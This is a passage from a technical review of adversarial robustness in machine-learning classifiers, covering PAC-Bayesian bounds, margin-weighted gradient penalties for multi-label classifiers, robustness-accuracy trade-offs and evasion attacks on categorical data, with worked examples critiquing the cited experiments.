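They also found that random changes to the weights visibly raised the adversarial loss only when the changes were about as large as the weights themselves, while worst-case changes did so at 0.5% of that size. Curvature could explain the difference. If the loss curves upwards in only one of 10,000 directions, a random change raises it on average by a ten-thousandth as much as the worst change of the same length.

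Xu and Zhang use the average version to study why robustness on test data often declines late in adversarial training. They model the random fluctuations of training as a Gaussian posterior, so the expected extra loss depends on the product of curvature and spread. By their estimates, lowering the learning rate initially reduces the spread in sharply curved directions, and robustness improves. The curvature then keeps growing until it outweighs the smaller spread. Adversarial weight perturbation suppresses the largest curvatures, though Xu and Zhang suggest it may do so too strongly.

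### Noise shaped to the network

Most of the spectral-norm bounds use independent noise of equal size for every weight. Two papers from 2026 relax this in different ways.

*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, by passing information between connected nodes. The attacker may change each node's features by up to $\varepsilon$ in L2 distance and may rewire the graph arbitrarily. The bound stays finite under any rewiring because the network normalises the connections, which prevents any graph from amplifying the signals passed between nodes.

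To first order, the scores for $K$ classes respond to changes in a block of weights along at most $K$ directions. Noise in the other directions can stay large, which keeps the divergence from the prior small. The bound's leading factor is then the number of classes instead of a quantity that depends on the network's width. If this factor falls from 512 to 2 with everything else fixed, the gap term becomes 16 times smaller. The result is purely theoretical, and the bound may still be vacuous for trained networks because it also depends on norms of the weight matrices.

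Jin and colleagues allow the noise in different weights to be correlated. Correlation increases the divergence when the prior treats the weights as independent. For two weights with the same variances as in the prior, a correlation of 0.9 adds 0.83 nats. Their training method, S²O, penalises such correlations, which it estimates from the activations inside the network. They report better robustness and generalisation with S²O alone and combined with other adversarial training methods, on several image datasets and on networks that include vision transformers. These experiments measure trained networks' accuracy, so they support the penalty but don't establish that the bound behind it is tight.

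## Penalising the perturbation term in training, and its cost in clean accuracy

A training method can try to lower the bound directly by minimising the clean loss and the perturbation term together. Yang and colleagues propose two penalties of this kind for multi-label classifiers and report that both improve robustness. They also argue that this improvement must reduce clean accuracy, because an attacker exploits the same correlations between labels that make a multi-label classifier accurate.

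### Adding the constant to the training loss

The first method, ARM-Primal, minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(W,z_i)+\frac\lambda n\sum_{i=1}^n C_{W,z_i},$$

where $C$ is the joint sensitivity constant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ equals the attack budget, this is exactly the upper bound on adversarial training risk for the weights $W$. For a linear classifier the objective is also convex, because $C$ is a maximum of norms, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

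With one label, the penalty is the dual norm of the weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that training a linear classifier against attacks essentially penalises the same norm. Adversarial training and ARM-Primal still differ on examples with large margins, where an attack cannot add any loss but ARM-Primal applies the full penalty.

If the penalty is too strong, it drives all the weights to zero. For one label and no offset, let $\mu$ be the training-sample average of the input multiplied by its label. Near zero weights, the mean hinge loss is $1-w\cdot\mu$, so moving away from zero lowers the total only if the loss falls faster than the penalty grows. When $\lambda$ is at least the length of $\mu$ (measured in the attack's norm), the best weights are exactly zero. With an offset, a strong enough penalty leaves a classifier that always gives the more common answer. No attack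 can change its predictions, but it never detects a rare label.

In a deep network, ARM-Primal penalises only the last layer, so training can shrink the penalty by rescaling the layers without changing the classifier. Yang and colleagues note that the penalty does not account for the earlier layers or for margins. Their second method addresses both problems.

### Gradients weighted by margin

ARM-SAE is named after the soft attackability estimator (SAE), which the greedy search approximates. SAE divides each label's gradient by the classifier's output for that label, then adds up the results for the worst subset of labels. For a linear classifier with one label, this is the reciprocal of the distance to the decision boundary, so an example 0.08 from the boundary has an SAE of 12.5.

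For training, Yang and colleagues replace the division by the score with a division by an exponential of the margin:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\max_{S}\Big\|\sum_{j\in S}q_j\,y_j\nabla h_j(x)\Big\|_*,\qquad q_j=\min\{e^{-u_j},\,1/\alpha\}.$$

Here $S$ can be any subset of the labels, $h_j$ is the score for label $j$, $u_j=y_jh_j(x)$ is its margin, $q_j$ is its weight in the sum, and $\alpha=0.01$. A label with margin 0 has weight 1, a label with margin 3 has weight 0.05, and a misclassified label with margin −2 has weight 7.4. The constant $\alpha$ caps the weight at 100.

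ARM-SAE penalises the input gradients of a second classification loss, the exponential loss $e^{-u_j}$, though the paper does not mention this. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is $-y_j\nabla h_j(x)\,e^{-u_j}$, which is the term in the formula's sum apart from its sign and the cap. To first order, the budget times the penalty is the most an attack could add to the exponential losses of any subset of labels.

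The penalty behaves differently from a norm when the weights grow. We again start from $w=(3,4)$ and three examples with margins 0.4, 1.2 and 3.0, and multiply the weights by 2 and by 10. The table shows each quantity averaged over the examples.

| Weights | ARM-Primal penalty | ARM-SAE penalty | SAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1.70 | 6.11 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1.81 | 6.11 |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 0.31 | 6.11 |

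All three rows make the same predictions and have the same distances to the boundary. ARM-Primal favours small weights, while either very small or very large weights can lower ARM-SAE. If a classifier separates the training data perfectly, both the hinge loss and the ARM-SAE penalty approach zero as its weights grow. A low training penalty is therefore not evidence of robustness, whereas the SAE score at least depends only on the shape of the decision boundaries.

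### The experiments on three datasets

Yang and colleagues tested the penalties on three datasets. Creepware is the phone-app data from the earlier examples. VOC2012 has 17,125 photographs and twenty object labels, and Planet has 40,479 satellite images and seventeen labels for weather and land use. They used linear support vector machines for the apps and Inception-V3 for the images. They split each dataset into 50% for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing.

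The experiments measured accuracy by F1 score, because most labels are absent from most examples. An F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. Micro F1 is computed over all the labels pooled together, while Macro F1 is the average of each label's score, so rare labels count as much as common ones. On clean test data, the original classifiers had Micro F1 scores of 0.76, 0.83 and 0.82 on the three datasets, and Macro F1 scores of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.36.

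The comparison included penalties on the L2 norm and on the nuclear norm (the sum of the weight matrix's singular values). It also included ARM-Single, which uses the same margin weights as ARM-SAE but computes each label's gradient norm separately and adds them up. The table shows Micro F1 and then Macro F1 under attack, at the smaller of each dataset's two budgets.

| Penalty | Creepware, budget 0.05 | VOC2012, budget 0.1 | Planet, budget 0.1 |
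|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.13 |
| L2 norm | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.22 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.17 |
| ARM-Single | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.20 |
| ARM-Primal | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.18 |
| ARM-SAE | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.53 / 0.24 |

Across both budgets, ARM-SAE has the best score in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception is Macro F1 on Creepware, where it is 0.01 behind the nuclear norm and ARM-Primal. That difference means little, because the test set has only about 193 apps, and finding a rare label in two more apps could close the gap. Every method does badly at the larger budgets, where the best Micro F1 scores are 0.22 on Creepware, 0.30 on VOC2012 and 0.13 on Planet.

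ARM-Primal penalises the perturbation term from the theorem. On Creepware, its Micro F1 is lower than the nuclear norm's, and ARM-SAE's is much higher than both. For a linear classifier, ARM-Primal and ARM-SAE differ only in the margin weights, so those weights account for the 0.10 difference in their Micro F1. This difference would be expected if applying the full penalty to every example is excessive.

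The comparison does not hold clean accuracy fixed. Each method used its own penalty strength, chosen from seventeen values between $10^{-8}$ and $10^8$, and the paper gives no clean scores for the rival methods. ARM-SAE's attacked scores of 0.53 and 0.42 on Creepware match a separate run whose clean Micro F1 was 0.70. With a weaker penalty, ARM-SAE's clean Micro F1 rose to 0.72, but its attacked scores fell to 0.44 and 0.40, slightly below the nuclear norm's 0.45 and 0.43. If the nuclear-norm classifier kept a clean Micro F1 above 0.72, it was the better choice at that level of clean accuracy.

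Yang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 1 between the SAE score and the estimated number of flipped labels on each dataset. With only five classifiers per dataset, two unrelated measures would rank them identically one time in 120, so the reported p-value of 0 is impossible for a single dataset. Agreement on all three datasets is stronger evidence, but the five classifiers differ only in the strength of one penalty, so the result may not hold for classifiers trained in different ways.

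None of these experiments evaluates the bound. Yang and colleagues do not estimate the conditional mutual information or the loss scale, and they do not compare a computed bound with a measured risk, whereas Mustafa and colleagues did so for their own bound. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an attack with a budget of 0.5 left an estimated 13.5 of the sixteen Creepware labels wrong, and every wrong label adds at least 1 to the hinge loss. If that classifier is typical of its training procedure, a valid bound on the adversarial hinge risk must be at least about 13.5, so it could hardly improve on the trivial limit of 16 wrong labels. With the strongest nuclear-norm penalty, the estimate was 4.3 wrong labels, which leaves more room for an informative bound.

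### Smaller gradients or less aligned labels

According to the theory, the gains come from weaker alignment between labels, but the penalties also shrink the gradients of individual labels, which would make a classifier more robust even if it had only one label. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that penalising input gradients protected single-label networks, including against attacks designed for other networks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) found that such a penalty was competitive with adversarial training and took a fraction of the training time. Small gradients can also make an attack fail without making the network robust, so Finlay checked the results with attacks that need no gradients and with certified bounds.

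ARM-Single helps separate the two explanations. For two gradients of length 1, its penalty is 2 at every angle, while the joint penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 as the gradients go from aligned to orthogonal. Only the joint penalty therefore directly favours turning the labels' gradients away from each other. On Creepware, ARM-Single raised Micro F1 under attack by 0.10 and ARM-SAE raised it by 0.19. The gains were 0.05 and 0.12 on VOC2012, and 0.07 and 0.12 on Planet.

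So roughly half of ARM-SAE's improvement can be achieved without a joint penalty. The other half is the paper's best evidence that treating the labels jointly helps. This evidence would be more convincing if the classifiers had equal clean accuracy, or if an experiment had fixed the length of every weight vector and varied only the angles.

### The argument for a trade-off

Yang and colleagues argue that a multi-label classifier becomes accurate by learning which labels occur together, and that this aligns the labels' weight vectors. Alignment lowers CMI, which improves accuracy on new clean data, but it also raises $C$, which makes the classifier easier to attack.

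Correlated labels often lead to aligned weights, but not always. Suppose two inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and each of two labels is the sign of its own input. The labels then agree on about 86% of examples. The weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are orthogonal, yet they predict both labels perfectly. A classifier with identical weights for both labels would get at least one label wrong on the other 14%. The correlation between the labels comes from the inputs, so the weights don't have to encode it.

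The claim that alignment lowers CMI rests on equation 5, which gives only an upper bound on CMI and fails for continuous weights. An algorithm that stores its training sample in one weight vector and copies that vector to every label has perfect alignment and the largest possible CMI, while one that always outputs the same orthogonal vectors has a CMI of zero. However, a second weight vector adds no information if it is an exact function of the first. A nearly exact copy can add information, because a tiny difference between two vectors can contain as much information about the sample as the vectors themselves.

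Even a real reduction in CMI would not guarantee better accuracy. CMI limits the gap between training and population risk, so a classifier that fits its training data worse can have a smaller gap but a higher population risk.

The link from alignment to $C$ holds in the main practical case, where labels usually agree and the weight vectors have fixed lengths. But a classifier with a larger $C$ is not necessarily less robust. Suppose both labels are always equal and the input is $(1,1)$ when they are positive and $(-1,-1)$ when they are negative. The table compares two perfectly accurate classifiers with weight vectors of length 1 under an L2 attack.

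| Weight vectors | $C$ | Budget needed to flip one label | Budget needed to flip both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0.71, 0.71) twice | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The aligned classifier is at least as robust as the other one at every budget, and strictly more robust for budgets between 1 and 1.41, even though its $C$ is larger. It uses both inputs for each label, and the resulting larger margins more than offset the shared attack. Dividing its weights by 1.41 would give both classifiers the same margins and the same $C$.

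The argument shows at most that two terms of an upper bound conflict, and only under extra conditions. Showing that accuracy and robustness themselves conflict requires separate evidence.

### The measured cost on Creepware

Yang and colleagues tested the trade-off by training Creepware classifiers with ARM-SAE at increasing penalty strengths. They measured the alignment of the weight vectors by their average absolute cosine. The attack budget was 0.05.

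| Penalty strength | Alignment | Clean Micro F1 | Clean Macro F1 | Attacked Micro F1 | Attacked Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Sixteen of the 256 pairs match a label with itself and always have a cosine of 1, so including them makes the fall in alignment look smaller. Without them, the average cosine fell from about 0.18 to 0.06.

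Micro F1 fell by 0.06 on clean data and rose by 0.19 under attack, which looks like a favourable trade. The trade looks much worse by Macro F1, which fell by 0.20 on clean data and rose by only 0.09 under attack. The rare labels must account for most of the loss. An app has about two of the sixteen labels on average, so a typical label is present in 13% of apps. A classifier that never predicts such a label is wrong on only those 13%, and no attack can make it wrong on the other 87%, but its F1 score for the label is zero.

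Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, analyse a similar problem in adversarial training for single-label classifiers. With two classes, the adversarial risk when both classes count equally exceeds the ordinary adversarial risk by

$$\big(\tfrac12-p\big)\big(R_{\text{rare}}-R_{\text{common}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the frequency of the rare class and the two risks are adversarial risks within each class. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data and the adversarial error rates are 0.8 and 0.3, the ordinary risk is 0.35 but the balanced risk is 0.55. Training on the ordinary risk does little to reduce the larger error. Zhang and colleagues respond by using larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes during training, and they report better robustness and balance on several datasets. An average of $C$ over training examples has the same bias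 towards common cases, so a similar adjustment might reduce the Macro F1 cost of the multi-label penalties.

The Creepware results are consistent with the trade-off argument but don't show what causes the trade-off, because alignment, gradient size and how readily the classifier predicts rare labels can all change with the penalty strength. The experiment also tested only one training method, on 483 training apps, so it doesn't show whether another method could have reached the same robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

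### When the cost is unavoidable

For some data, no method can avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues study a model with two kinds of input. Each robust input has a mean of $\mu_1$ times the label, where $\mu_1$ is larger than the L∞ budget. Each non-robust input has a smaller mean of $\mu_2$ times the label, and the attacker can reverse its sign. All the inputs have independent normal noise with the same variance.

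Suppose there is one robust input with $\mu_1=1$ and a hundred non-robust inputs with $\mu_2=0.2$, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the two classes are equally common. The most accurate classifier on clean data weights each input by its average, because a hundred weak signals together are more informative than one strong one. Under attack, the best linear classifier weights each input by its average minus the budget, and gives zero weight to any input whose average is below the budget.

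| L∞ budget | Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Best on clean data | 1.3% | 71.9% |
| 0.3 | Best linear under attack | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| 0.1 | Best on clean data | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.1 | Best linear under attack | 1.6% | 8.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, a robust classifier must stop using the hundred weak inputs, and clean error rises twelvefold. At 0.1, the attacker cannot reverse those inputs, and clean error rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues prove that training with a perturbation between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$ never lowers the weights on robust inputs or raises those on non-robust inputs at any step. Such training therefore moves towards the robust classifier and its higher clean error.

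This example has only one label, so its trade-off is unrelated to alignment. The alternating intervals in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* also made a trade-off unavoidable, because every input lay near a point with the opposite label.

Other comparisons suggest that much of the clean accuracy lost in practice depends on the method. In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, kernel classifiers were far more accurate under attack than ordinary networks with nearly the same clean accuracy. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, learn robust numerical codes for the categories in a table and pass them to decision-tree models, which become more robust while keeping their high accuracy. These results show that some classifiers fell short of the best available compromise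 between robustness and clean accuracy, but not that this compromise involves no loss of clean accuracy.

### Inputs made of categories

Many security and medical systems use categorical inputs, such as event types or diagnosis codes. Categories can't change by small amounts, so the budget is usually the number of features an attacker may change. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack*, an earlier study of discrete data, linked a classifier's vulnerability to its regularity (how smoothly its output responds to changes in its input).

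The linear formula carries over to categorical features. For each feature, the attacker's best choice is the replacement category that lowers the margin most. With a budget of $k$ changes, the attacker picks the $k$ features with the largest reductions, and the sum of those reductions replaces the budget times the dual norm. If three features can lower the margin by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, two changes can lower it by at most 1.4. For several labels, the same calculation applies to every subset of labels, and the largest result bounds the added loss.

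A budget on the number of changed features favours classifiers that spread their weight over many features. Suppose the absolute weights on binary features sum to 5. If five features have a weight of 1 each, five changes can alter the score by 5. If 500 features have a weight of 0.01 each, five changes can alter it by only 0.05. An L∞ penalty would be the same for both classifiers.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses an information-theoretic analysis of adversarial risk to identify what makes classifiers of categorical data vulnerable. Its Theorem 2 implies that perturbing more sensitive features can raise adversarial risk. The paper also shows that, although exact certification is NP-hard, a greedy search can certify classifiers that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. The condition matters because features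 can interact. If a classifier's output changes only when two features change together, changing either one alone has no effect, so a greedy search has no basis for picking either.

A companion paper, *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022), shows how vulnerable ordinary classifiers of this kind are. Its attack, FEAT, ranks features by their gradients and then tries changes to the highest-ranked ones.

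| Data | Changes allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 6 words | 97% |
| Network intrusion reports | 5 of 20 log entries | 92% |
| Windows malware | 14 of 5,000 signatures | 91% |
| Health records | 6 diagnosis codes | 94% |

Changing exactly five entries in an intrusion report can produce about $2.5\times10^{19}$ versions, since each entry has 1,103 possible replacements. FEAT needed 111 evaluations of the classifier on average, while a greedy search needed about 37,000 and succeeded only 80% of the time.

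The paper's Theorem 1 supports ranking features by gradient, but it does not guarantee that a classifier with a small gradient is safe. If at most $\zeta$ features change, the theorem's bound on the change in a wrong class's score includes a term $M\zeta/2$, which remains even when the gradient is zero. $M$ depends on how the classifier behaves around the input.

*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (2023) makes adversarial training practical by letting the attack adjust a probability for each category, which turns the discrete search into a continuous problem. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) instead penalise sensitivity without running any attack. Their theory links adversarial risk to how strongly the output depends on each feature and to the shape of the decision boundary.

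Zhou and colleagues' measure, IGSG, combines integrated gradients with smoothed gradients. An integrated gradient averages the slope along a path from a reference input, and a smoothed gradient averages it over noisy copies of the input. Averaging suits categorical data, where every change is a jump. On the steep ramp from the discussion of deep networks, the slope at 0 is zero, but the average slope between 0 and 0.1 is 10, which gives the correct rise of 1. They report that penalising IGSG beat the best existing robust training methods by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average in accuracy under attack, with the clearest gains on data with many features.

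### Which measurements predict robustness on new data

A useful predictor could be computed from the training data and would rank classifiers by their adversarial risk on new data. Yang and colleagues computed the SAE score on test examples, so its agreement with the number of flipped labels shows that it measures vulnerability at known inputs, but not that a low score in training carries over to new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that loss gradients differed strikingly between training and test sets, which gives reason to doubt that it does. Finlay's robustness bounds also apply to only one image at a time.

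Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the attack budget, and when it does, no single number can rank them correctly at every budget. Yang and colleagues present the SAE score's independence from the budget as an advantage, but it means the score cannot reflect such changes. Suppose one classifier has half its examples at distance 0.05 from the boundary and half at distance 10, while another has all of them at distance 1. Their mean SAE scores are about 10 and 1, which makes the second look more robust. The second does have the lower error rate under attack at a budget of 0.5 (0 against 0.5), but it has the higher one at a budget of 2 (1 against 0.5).

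Measures based on the size of the weights have also done poorly. The spectral-norm bounds that Xiao and colleagues computed rose under adversarial training, as the gaps did, but did not reliably predict the size of a gap. Clean accuracy can even be misleading, since the single-step training runs that lost their robustness had higher clean accuracy than those that kept it.

Some recent work studies the course of training instead of the final weights. Xu and Zhang attribute drops in robustness late in training to increasing curvature of the loss. Zhang and colleagues bound the final adversarial risk by two quantities. The first is the average, over training steps, of each updated classifier's loss on attacks made against the previous classifier. The second grows with the distance between the attacked data at consecutive steps, so it is large when the best attacks keep changing.

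The second quantity is a plausible warning sign, but the bound is hard to use. With equal weights on the steps, a shift at step $t$ of $T$ counts in proportion to $t/T$. If every shift contributed 0.01 before this weighting, a thousand steps would add about 5 to the bound, making it vacuous for any loss between 0 and 1. The shifts would have to shrink quickly during training for the bound to be informative, and a training method that achieved this could still do badly on rare classes.
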